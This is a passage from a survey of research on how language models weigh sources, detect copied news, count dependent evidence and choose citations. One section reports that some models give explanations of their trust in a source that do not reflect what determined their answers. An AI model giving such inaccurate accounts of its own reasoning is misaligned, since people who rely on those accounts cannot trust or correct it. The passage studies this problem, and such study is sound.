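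Vincent and colleagues describe 56% as barely better than chance, although finding a passage in an article isn't a choice between two equally likely outcomes. The figure is also hard to interpret because half of the statements had no explanation to find, and because the researchers tested models from 2025 or earlier with their optional reasoning switched off. Most importantly, the benchmark measures whether a model can find the reason a reporter gives for quoting someone. The person's own reason for speaking may be quite different, and the reporter may not know it.

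Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and colleagues studied that other kind of reason in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (2025). They used controlled experiments from cognitive science in which the reader has to allow for an adviser's interests. The models discounted biased advice much as people do, and by roughly the amount a rational calculation gives. Their judgements of real sponsored adverts online matched the calculation much less closely, partly because other details distracted them. A prompt that drew attention to the source's intentions and incentives brought the judgements a good deal closer to the calculation.

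Models can therefore take a motive into account when it is obvious or when somebody reminds them, but they may overlook it in ordinary text. This is more hopeful than a complete inability would be, because a reminder is easy to give, though historians learn to consider motive without one.

In the Polish essays, some models readily accepted doubtful claims. Several topics offered a thesis that good candidates were supposed to reject or qualify, such as that wars with Turkey were the main cause of Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 argued for the thesis in two thirds of its essays, compared with only 11% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, almost the same as the 14.69 average for those that took the right side.

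### Building a case from evidence

Gao and colleagues tried to measure what historians do once they have their sources. Six historians wrote 400 questions about the imperial examinations, with an average of 27 scoring criteria per answer. On the questions about terms, facts and reasoning, Qwen3-235B scored 28 out of 100, the highest of any model with a standard prompt. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27, and GPT-5.2 scored 14 with reasoning switched on.

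Qwen3-235B met 38% of the criteria for reasoning from evidence, and Gemini 3 Pro met about a quarter. The models often stated a conclusion without a complete chain of evidence or a correct timeline. They did worse on the criteria for bringing together different viewpoints, where no model met more than 23%. The researchers interpret this as a failure to resolve conflicting historical records. That may be right, but these criteria are about synthesising scholars' views, and a model could fail them simply by not mentioning that scholars disagree. The viewpoint criteria also make up less than 1% of the total.

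A score of 28 looks very low, but the best models were competitive on historical reasoning with the roughly 20 history professors and doctoral students who took the same test, some with reference books and some without. The models fell far behind the historians with books on explaining terms and stating facts. Nearly 60% of the criteria reward particular facts, so a short answer can score badly even if it is well argued. Prompting also made a large difference, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doubling its score from 13 to 26 when given a more professional prompt.

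Giving the models retrieved documents helped much less than one might expect, because the collections contained few good sources on ancient China and the retrieved passages were often irrelevant or too thin to use. An AI research assistant with the same collections would have the same problem, however well it judged sources.

### Is historical reasoning beyond current models?

Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compares five history benchmarks, some of which suggest that models have expert-level ability and others that they fail dramatically. He finds that scores fall sharply when the models could not have seen the questions in training, when the questions move from Western to world history, and when models have to write an answer instead of choosing one. He concludes that the models are good at recognising patterns but cannot yet reason historically.

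He submitted the article in November 2025, and most of the results described here come from later models.

| Study | Newest models tested | Selected result |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | At best 56% on why a reporter quoted a source |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | At best 28 out of 100 with a standard prompt |
| Trzoss and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 97% overall, but only three of eight models reliably found the earliest document |
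| Chen and Zhang | GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash (2026) | Up to 100% on identifying people from supplied evidence |
| Underwood and colleagues | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | At best 72 on writing in period, where genuine text averages 90 |

The performance gap between Western and other history has narrowed among the best models. Six of the eight models in the Polish study scored 2 to 11 percentage points lower on Polish history than on world history, but the difference was negligible for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

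Memorisation cannot explain all of the recent high scores either. To test for it, Underwood and colleagues removed obscure names from 60 passages in their source books and asked four models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts, yet the newest models scored over 90 at filling gaps in period texts. The Polish papers are weaker evidence against memorisation, because the questions and official answers are online and may have been in the training data.

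Hutchinson's point about written answers has held up better. In *Chronologic*, models can often recognise what is wrong with a passage they could not write well themselves. The Polish essays are weak evidence against him. Nearly all of them got top marks, but the marking scheme ignored which side an essay took, which makes it a poor test of reasoning.

His conclusion was reasonable for the models he could examine, but it is now too sweeping. Scores for writing in period rose from 26 for GPT-4o in 2024 to 72 for GPT-5.6 two years later, and models can use evidence about a person very well when someone has prepared it for them. The question about the three documents fits his argument best, because the models that failed it had recognised the documents but could not use the facts they had to decide which came first.

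## How well models tell confirmation from copying

Once historians know which document came first, they ask whether the later ones depend on it. An AI research assistant faces the same question in almost every search, because many pages repeat a popular claim from the same source. If the assistant counts each page as independent evidence, it will be far too confident in the claim.

### What another source adds

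Suppose the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 1 before anyone reports on it. A source that is right 65% of the time then reports that the claim is true. It would do so with probability 0.65 if the claim were true and 0.35 if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, the report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, which brings the probability to 65%.

A second report multiplies the odds by 1.86 again, as long as its errors are independent of the first one's. This means that a mistake by the first source makes a mistake by the second no more likely. For *n* independent reports that agree:

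odds after the reports = odds before × (0.65 ÷ 0.35)ⁿ

Two such reports raise the odds to 3.4 to 1, a probability of about 78%. Six raise them to 41 to 1, or about 98%.

Now suppose there are only two sources, and two other websites reprint each of them word for word. The assistant finds six reports, but the four reprints add no evidence, so the right answer is still 78%. If it counts all six as independent, it arrives at 98%. That answer implies it will be wrong in about one in 42 such cases, when it will actually be wrong in more than one in five.

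Many reports fall somewhere between a reprint and an independent account. Two journalists who interview the same witness each do some work of their own, but if the witness is mistaken, both articles probably will be too. Statisticians handle such cases by working out an effective number of sources, meaning how many independent ones would be worth as much. For *k* sources whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, it is:

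*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits this result to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. The result comes from the variance of an average. If each estimate has error variance σ², the average of *k* correlated estimates has variance σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]/*k*, while the average of *n* independent ones has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the formula.

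With three sources and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent sources is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5. Adding more sources with the same correlation soon makes little difference. A hundred of them are equivalent to just under two independent ones, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

The formula assumes that the sources give numerical estimates, such as the size of a crowd, with normally distributed errors, so it is an approximation for yes-or-no reports. It also assumes that all the sources are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated, which fails if two of three newspapers share an owner. Finally, it requires a value for ρ, which a research assistant reading web pages usually doesn't have.

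### How much news is copied

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured how often news outlets publish near-copies of one another's articles. They randomly sampled 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and compared the first 2,000 characters of each. Their detector splits each text into overlapping five-word runs and links two articles from different outlets if about 60% or more of the distinct runs in the pair appear in both. It joins linked articles into chains.

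The detector linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy elsewhere. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of its source archive and the matching articles for many copies were missing. Most chains of copies had two outlets, but 165 had more than ten.

Of 150 linked pairs examined more closely, 123 involved copying. The source was a news agency in 52 pairs, a newspaper with the same owner in 40, other licensed material in 22 and a press release in eight. In one pair, an aggregator had republished an article. The other 27 were false matches between pages that shared standard text, such as a login notice. Removing such text before the comparison eliminated nearly all of them.

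An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs without seeing its answers, and they agreed with each other every time on whether one report depended on the other. The articles date from before chatbots made rewriting easy, so copies may be harder to recognise today.

### Whether models treat copies as confirmation

Metales and colleagues then tested how copies affect a model's beliefs. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, such as the city where someone was born. Each model read short reports attributed to invented newspapers and answered whether the claim was true. The models could know nothing about these people, so the reports were the only evidence.

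| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three copies, with a table showing their origin | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
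| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three different wordings, with a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

*Share of false claims accepted as true.*

Three reprints of one wire story raised the share of claims accepted from 6% to 71% in Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% in phi4, although reprints contain no new evidence. Telling these two small models that the reports were reprints made no significant difference. Llama 3.2 apparently responds to the number of outlets, because it rejected every claim when all three copies came from the same newspaper. Both models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, and the reason is unclear.

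Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted most claims after a single report, so copies could have little further effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, and it largely followed the note about the common source.

However, the note lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate too far. Three reports known to come from one source should be as credible as a single report, which this model accepted 64% of the time. With the note, it accepted none of the false claims and none of the true claims about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning rather than using it to count sources. An incorrect note could therefore make it reject real news.

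Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. Different wording is poor evidence of independence, since anybody can reword an article. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found that rewording a source can persuade a model more than adding other sources does. The experiment used disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Models first answered from memory, then read up to ten documents that opposed their answer. The documents were different web pages in one version and paraphrases of a single page in the other.

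All four models changed their answers more often after reading the paraphrases than after reading different pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 76% of the time for paraphrases and 64% for different pages, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 70% and 63% of the time. With only one or two documents, Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer more often for different pages, but with more documents it did so more often for paraphrases. Repetition had less effect when the model had already seen one document on each side.

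Naphade calls this an illusory truth effect, after the psychological finding that people rate repeated statements as truer. That may be right, but the two sets of documents also differed in quality. Most of the web pages offered weak evidence, and a language model wrote the paraphrases, so some paraphrases may have been clearer than the web pages. People make a similar mistake when they combine sources. Shao and colleagues cite studies of "correlation neglect" and the "illusion of consensus".

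Models do much better when a text sets out who observed what. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which messengers pass on reports from original observers. They changed one feature at a time by repeating a report, having a second messenger pass on the same observation, or giving the second messenger a separate observation. The table shows how far each change shifted some of the models' choices, in percentage points. A negative figure is a shift in the opposite direction.

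| Model | Same report repeated | Second messenger, same observation | Second messenger, separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |

All 11 models with usable results for this test, including some small ones, responded most to a separate observation. This is roughly what a historian would want, but the scenarios had no correct answer, so they cannot show whether a shift was the right size. Claude Opus 4.7 still gave some weight to plain repetition.

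The results also depended on what other information the models had. In another part of the test, Zhang and colleagues also varied the observers' past accuracy. Whether the reports had separate origins then shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points, but it shifted GPT-6 Sol's by less than one because GPT-6 Sol relied almost entirely on past accuracy. A model may therefore discount copies in one setting and ignore their common origin in another.

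The results also depend on the prompt. Two Qwen models became about 10 points more sensitive to a separate observation when the prompt organised the facts by source instead of restating them in prose. A smaller Qwen model gained 22 points when the prompt added a rule about weighing evidence.

### Detecting copies and rewrites

Web pages rarely explain where their information came from, so an assistant usually has to work it out. The five-word detector does this well for lightly edited copies. Metales and colleagues edited 200 articles the way newspapers edit agency copy, removing the credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. The detector linked 92% of these copies to the originals, but it linked none when three language models rewrote the same articles in their own words.

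To catch rewrites, the researchers looked at the facts an article contains instead of its phrasing. A rewrite usually keeps the names, dates, figures and quotations of the original, whereas a reporter who has done separate work tends to bring new ones. Their entity-novelty test compares a later report with an earlier one on a similar topic:

novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one ÷ all items in the later report

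If a later article contains 20 such items and 16 of them were in the earlier article, its novelty is 4/20, or 0.2. The test flags anything below 0.4 as a copy. It caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, and 74% when phi4 was instructed to invent extra names and quotations to make the article look independent. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports.

The test failed on a more ordinary kind of dependence. In 63 pairs of real articles, both reports drew on the same agency story, press release or interview, but the second journalist had usually added something. The test detected only 17% of these pairs. It would probably also miss the newspaper article about the CDC's vaccine page, which added quotations but no evidence for the CDC's claim.

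Metales and colleagues suggest adding other signs of copying, including agency credits, ownership records, publication times and the shared mistakes that manuscript editors rely on. The test also doesn't account for what a report says about the names in it. "The minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same items, so a report that contradicts another can look like a copy of it.

### Showing the model one report per chain

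A note about copying did not help Llama 3.2 or phi4, but removing the copies did. Metales and colleagues built a system in which a small model keeps learning from a stream of news, and a second model, the judge, decides which claims the small model may learn. They then had software remove the copies that detectors had found and pass the judge only the earliest report in each chain.

They inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real articles, then ran both detectors on the articles. The judge read each outlet's name and the sentence containing the claim.

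| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, spread by reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, spread by rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, spread by rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

*Share of claims that the judge accepted.*

The figures for reprints make the method look better than it is, because the researchers had used the same detector to find those chains. The figures for rewrites do not have this problem. With the filter, Llama 3.2 accepted 10 percentage points fewer true claims, since repetition had been leading it to accept true claims as well as false ones. In an earlier simulation with four judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the least from the filter because it accepted claims even from a single report, which filtering cannot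 correct.

Simple counting was a poor replacement for the judge. In the simulation, a rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every false claim that spread by copying, but only a quarter of the true ones. Requiring two separate chains, like a newsroom's two-source rule, blocked the half of the true claims that came from one source and still let in 57% of the copied false claims. A single missed copy looks like a second source, and if the detector catches each copy 92% of the time, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

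Scoring research assistants by how many sources they cite rewards them for treating copies as confirmation. The grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) avoid this by requiring separate checks of whether an answer relies on at least two sources and whether those sources are independent.

### When counting each source once makes answers worse

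Some developers tell the model in its prompt to count each source once. This is right for exact copies, but whether it is right for several different reports from one source depends on how much each report adds. Shao and colleagues measured this in small artificial worlds where a program can calculate the correct answer.

Each world has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that issue three reports each. A source forms a belief about the fact, and each of its reports either repeats that belief or reverses it. Every report has a 65% chance of being right, but the dependence varies. Dependence is the correlation between two reports from the same source in whether they are right. At a dependence of 0.3, for example, the source's belief is right about 75% of the time and each report reverses it about 20% of the time. A report is then right with probability 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65.

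The next table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth. The last column gives the correct probability when all six reports agree and the odds start out even.

| Dependence | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | Worth by the effective-number formula | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 83% |
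| 1 | 1 | 1 | 78% |

Someone who counts each source once will always answer 78%. That answer is correct when the dependence is 1, meaning the reports are copies, but 20 percentage points too low when the dependence is 0, meaning the reports come from the same source but err independently.

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 of these worlds to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The prompt stated how the reports arose, including all the probabilities. Each model answered once without further guidance and once after being told to use only the earliest report from each source. The researchers scored each answer by the squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one, so lower is better.

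Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5's and GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were already within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two of the 2,976 worlds. With it, they followed the rule exactly in every world, even when that meant ignoring good evidence. At a dependence of 0, this raised their average squared error from almost nothing to 0.044. At a dependence of 1, it did no harm, because the rule then gives the correct answer.

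Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports at every level of dependence. It mostly followed the instruction too. The instruction raised its error by 0.030 at a dependence of 0 and lowered it by 0.030 at a dependence of 1, and it started to help somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

GPT-6 Luna had the opposite fault and tended to repeat the starting probability regardless of the reports. The instruction improved its score by 0.014 at a dependence of 0, although it followed the rule exactly in only 165 of the 744 worlds at that level. In 164 of those, the rule's answer was the same as the starting probability. The improvement came from moving somewhat towards the evidence rather than from following the rule exactly.

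A test of whether models follow the rule would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order at a dependence of 0, giving perfect marks to the two that the rule harmed most. A developer needs to compare the same model's answers with and without the instruction, on questions with known answers.

It also matters which report the rule keeps, because a source's earliest report may disagree with its other two. Using the majority of each source's reports instead would cut the rule's error at a dependence of 0 from 0.045 to 0.019. Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, in which they explained that copies add nothing but that different reports from one source may add something. The note almost never made answers worse, but it helped Claude Haiku 5.5 much less than the strict rule did when dependence was high.

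Information about sources can also make models discount evidence that deserves full weight. According to Shao and colleagues, *Copies or Sources?* (J. Gao, R. Li and colleagues, 2026) found that statements about sources slightly weakened the effect of documents that were not copies. For a claim near 50%, the effect shrank by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Several clinical reports from one trial pose the same difficulty, because they share patients but may not contain the same findings.

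The near-perfect answers of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol show that current models can do the arithmetic when they are given the numbers. In a follow-up on 998 worlds, the prompt described the level of dependence in words instead of giving the exact figure. The two models matched the answer based on full information in 319 and 435 worlds, respectively. They lacked the information needed to reproduce that answer, so the misses are not a failure of reasoning. But this task is closer to that of a research assistant, which has to estimate the dependence before it can calculate anything.

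### Sources that coordinate without copying

Two outlets can also agree to publish the same false claim and then write separate articles with different wording, names and quotations. The detectors don't link these articles because neither copies the other. When Metales and colleagues tested this on real articles, showing one report per chain lowered the share of false claims that phi4 accepted only from 62% to 61%, and Llama 3.2's share stayed at 30%. A rule that required two chains accepted 99% of the false claims.

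Coordinated reports can be even weaker evidence than copied ones. A report and its copy still count as one source, but if two outlets would publish a claim whether or not it was true, their reports don't change the odds that it is true.

An assistant will seldom detect that sources have coordinated, but it can allow for the possibility. Suppose two sources are each right 65% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that they agreed beforehand to assert a claim whether or not it is true. The probability that both assert it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.65² if the claim is true and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35² if it is false. If the claim started at even odds, it is now about 70% likely to be true, compared with 78% if coordination were ruled out.

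Under the same 10% suspicion, six agreeing sources bring the probability to only 62%, which is lower than with two. Six independent sources of this quality would all support a true claim only about 8% of the time, so perfect agreement begins to suggest that it was arranged. Historians are similarly wary of accounts that match too closely.

Sources can also share errors without intending to deceive. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* points out that three AI agents may provide much less independent information than one would expect from three messages if they use the same type of model, document collection or search tool. If an assistant asks other models to check its answer, they may therefore make the same mistake and appear to confirm it.

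It may be impossible to detect coordination from the articles alone, because careful conspirators can write exactly what independent reporters would have written. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as records of who owns or pays the outlets, which lateral reading can uncover. Metales and colleagues propose using ownership and publication times, but they have not yet tested either on coordinated sources.

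## Whether a model's grade changes its answer

Ownership records and copy detectors help only if an assistant acts on what they show. A model may correctly judge that a source is weak, or that two reports share an origin, yet not change its answer. In intelligence services, one person grades a report, for example as B2, and another decides what to do about it. A language model does both, but that doesn't guarantee that its grade will affect its answer.

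### Two reports from one trial

One clinical trial often produces several papers. The first gives the main result, and later ones may cover side effects, particular groups of patients or a longer follow-up. All of them can support the same claim, but they draw on the same patients. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take this overlap into account.

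One of the claims Krishna and colleagues use is that the drug erenumab makes migraines less frequent. The model starts with the main paper from a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then have two papers they can add, a later analysis of STRIVE and the main paper from a separate trial called ARISE. They used trial registration numbers and publication records to match each paper to its trial.

In the recognition task, the model sees both extra papers and picks the one that adds independent evidence. In the aggregation task, it sees the first paper and only one of the extra ones. It judges how well the two support the claim and fills in a form with a yes-or-no entry for independent corroboration. The tasks run in separate conversations, so the model can't see its answer to one while doing the other. The researchers ran each recognition question ten times, five in each order, and each aggregation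 question five times.

The table gives the results for the first three drugs, which treat migraine, asthma and kidney disease.

| Model | Picked the separate trial | Counted the same trial's second paper as independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30 of 30 | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15 of 30 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 30 | 5 of 5 |

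*Totals are smaller where a model's answers broke the required format.*

GPT-5.5 always recognised the separate trial, but it also always counted the second paper from the same trial as independent evidence. It handled other evidence better, giving no extra credit to exact repeats, ignoring favourable results from the wrong kind of patient, and taking note of results that contradicted the claim. Gemma and Llama got half of the recognition questions right, the score a model would get by always picking the paper in the same position.

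The gap is partly due to the wording of the instructions, which explains GPT-5.5's errors much better than Qwen3-4B's. The recognition instructions define independent evidence and specify that a follow-up of the same study doesn't qualify. The basic aggregation instructions don't define it, so a model might interpret "independent corroboration" as a separate publication. When Krishna and colleagues added the rule to the aggregation task for the kidney drug, GPT-5.5 stopped making the mistake. Qwen3-4B still made it in all five runs, even when the instructions spelled out which papers came from the same trial.

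The researchers tried a similar remedy on two more treatments, for HIV and lung cancer. They told the models to group the papers by trial before judging the claim. This instruction is milder than a rule to count each source once, because a second paper may still add detail. For both treatments, GPT-5.5 went from making the mistake four times in five to never making it, and it still credited the separate trial every time. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B made the mistake every time, with or without the instruction.

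Few users would think to write such an instruction, so GPT-5.5's default behaviour still matters. But the first paper already supported each claim, so a wrong entry on the form probably wouldn't make the medical conclusion wrong. The likely harm is that a reader would think two trials agree when there was only one. Five treatments are also a small sample, and running the same question repeatedly shows only that the answer is stable. Krishna and colleagues did not test the most obvious remedy, which is to show the model its own recognition answer before it weighs the evidence.

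### When a message claims an origin

Models also give a message more weight because of its claimed origin, even when nothing authenticates that claim. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* measured this with problems such as 4 × 28 + 15. The answer is 127, but the model also receives a message proposing 137, either as tool output or as a sentence from the user.

All nine models in the arithmetic tests adopted wrong answers more often when those answers were attributed to a tool. The attribution multiplied the odds of adopting a wrong answer by about three for Qwen3-4B and about a hundred for Llama 3.1 70B. The tool's name made little difference.

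Every model also adopted the user's number more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is", even though the first wording didn't prove that anyone had used a calculator. The median difference was about 18 percentage points.

Trusting a calculator over a guess makes sense only if the calculator exists, and anyone who writes the text can claim that an answer came from one. A web page can just as easily attribute a claim to a peer-reviewed study. The arithmetic tests did not cover web pages, but Schuster and colleagues found that models favour a fictional government office over a fictional private person, which suggests that a written attribution also sways models when they read web pages.

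The study separates two effects of a message with a formula:

final odds = (starting odds)ʷ × push from the message

The starting odds are the model's odds on the proposed answer against the correct one before it reads the message. The exponent *w* measures how much of its earlier view the model keeps. Under Bayes' theorem, *w* is 1 and the source's reliability affects only the push.

Suppose a model at first favours 127 over 137 by 100 to 1. If *w* is 1, the message has to overcome odds of 100 to 1. If *w* is 0.5, it has to overcome only 10 to 1, and if *w* is 0, the model has discarded its earlier view. The measured values ran from 0.30 to 0.85 for messages from a user and from 0 to 0.44 for messages from a tool. A message that claims to come from a tool thus pushes the model harder towards its answer, which is rational, but it also makes the model give up more of its earlier view, which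 is not.

A model may adopt a wrong answer even after correctly rejecting it. In logic puzzles where a solution must satisfy every condition, the models first judged proposed solutions as a separate task, then solved the puzzles while shown the same proposals. Depending on the model, they adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals they had already rejected. In some scientific problems, the rate reached 99.4%.

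In a Llama model, the researchers could also read the model's verdict on a proposal from an internal signal, but altering that signal left the answer almost unchanged. In a Gemma model, altering the signal did change the answer. When the researchers forced a different answer, the model's stated verdict could change to match it. An assistant's explanation of why it trusted a source may therefore be a poor guide to what determined its answer.

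The results show that a developer can't assume a model that passes a grading test will use its grades. They don't show how often the strongest current assistants ignore their own judgement of a website, because the models tested were openly available ones with at most about 70 billion weights, working on problems they could in principle check for themselves.

### What assistants cite

In ordinary use an assistant also chooses which sources to cite, and its choices are some evidence of whether it judges sources by any standard. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) compared four assistants on 100 claims about health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters in various countries. They gave each assistant six prompts for each claim, half written as if by a user who wanted to check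 the claim and half as if by one who already believed it.

Their main measure relies mostly on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of publishers:

credibility rate = sources rated "mostly factual" or better ÷ all classified sources

They also had a model split each answer into separate statements and check whether the cited pages supported them.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
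| Credibility rate | 75% | 71% | 86% | 80% |
| Sources with low ratings | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Average sources per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Conversations citing disinformation | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Statements that a cited source supports | 83% | 85% | 86% | 74% |
| Statements that a low-rated source supports | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Perplexity had the highest credibility rate and GPT-5 had the lowest. Only 2% of GPT-5's sources had low ratings, so its low rate comes mainly from sources in the middle of the scale. It also cited about three times as many sources as Perplexity, which gave it more chances to include a bad one. The four assistants made about 130 citations of disinformation on the war in Ukraine, roughly three quarters of them from outlets tied to Russian propaganda.

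An answer may link to a false story in order to refute it, so the check on individual statements is more informative here. It showed that very few statements rested on low-rated sources. Qwen Chat seldom cited such sources, but when one of its answers did, about 60% of the factual statements in that answer rested on them, so the model apparently did little to limit their influence.

GPT-5 sometimes switched to a slower "thinking" mode. Its credibility rate was 86% in the 58 conversations where it did so and 70% in the other 542. Reasoning may have improved its choice of sources, but the switch was automatic, so the two sets of questions may have differed.

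The test was easier for the assistants than open research would be. All the claims came from published fact-checks, and about 89% of the GPT-4o and GPT-5 conversations cited at least one fact-checking site, so an assistant could often find and repeat somebody else's verdict. Vykopal and colleagues also rated publishers rather than individual pages. They classed government websites as credible, so an assistant that cited the CDC's page on vaccines and autism would have gained credit.

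### A different measure and a different winner

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded pages instead of publishers, and its ranking looks very different. The study collected 3,996 sources from 12 systems answering 100 questions, which ranged from shopping advice to disputed issues. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures. The three content measures are relevance, factual accuracy and objectivity. The other five are freshness, clear ownership, an accountable author, the standing of the website and a readable layout. The overall score, out of 100, gives each content measure one and a half times the weight of each of the others.

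GPT-5 came first with 89.1, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83.4. Perplexity came tenth with 78.5, below an ordinary Google search at 79.9. Relevance and layout, which have little to do with credibility, can't explain the reversal, because GPT-5 also beat Perplexity on accuracy, objectivity and the standing of its websites. The questions were different, and the versions of the products may have been too. A claim that Perplexity or ChatGPT "cites better sources" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked and how the sources were scored.

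The scores also call for some caution. Two graduate students graded 45 pages to calibrate the scoring model, whose scores differed from their average grade by 0.37 to 0.91 points, depending on the measure. Many of the differences between systems are smaller than that, although averaging over hundreds of pages removes some of the error. One of the researchers is also affiliated with the company that owns Gensee, the search tool that came third.

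A model with good sources could still answer poorly. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5 had the best sources and the most correct answers (18%). GPT-4o had the third-best sources of the eight chat models but the fewest correct answers (5%). Answers counted as correct only if they exactly matched the reference answer, which partly explains why all the figures are so low.

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used questions that real people had put to chatbots. It measured the share of sources with a high rating, counting only news, scientific, government, encyclopedic and archival sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. It also ran an automatic fact-checker on the answers to simple factual questions, with and without web search.

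| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-rated sources, factual questions | 77% | 63% | 67% |
| High-rated sources, analytical questions | 76% | 70% | 72% |
| Factual accuracy without search | 0.890 | 0.867 | 0.878 |
| Factual accuracy with search | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.852 |

GPT-5.4 retrieved the best-rated sources, but its accuracy barely improved. Gemini retrieved the worst-rated sources and was the only model whose accuracy improved significantly. This suggests that the average rating of an assistant's sources is a weak guide to the accuracy of its answers. It isn't evidence that poor sources help, because Gemini had the most room to improve and was the smallest kind of model in the test.

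The ratings also cover few of the pages that assistants find. Claude's searches for analytical questions returned 18,262 results, but only 2,366 counted towards its score. Ceron and colleagues had excluded shops, blogs and similar sites, and other results had no rating.

In the two studies that used Media Bias/Fact Check, low-rated sources made up at most about 4% of the rated sources, so current assistants mostly avoid the worst publishers. None of the three studies tested whether an assistant's citations were independent of one another. An answer that cited five newspapers could score very well in all three studies even if every newspaper had reprinted the same agency story.

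### Applying the grade outside the model

A developer who doubts that the model will use a grade can apply it beforehand. Retrieval software normally ranks documents by similarity, a number for how closely a document's meaning matches the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply that number by a weight for the type of source:

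score = similarity × source weight

The weight is 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for an organisation's report, 0.50 for a blog, 0.40 for user-generated text and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Sources of unknown type get 0.35. The software takes the 15 most similar documents, reorders them by this score and keeps five.

They tested the method on ten medical questions with a collection of 120 documents, including ten false ones they had planted. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of planted documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the ten questions, even though all the planted documents were accurately labeled as AI-generated or user-generated.

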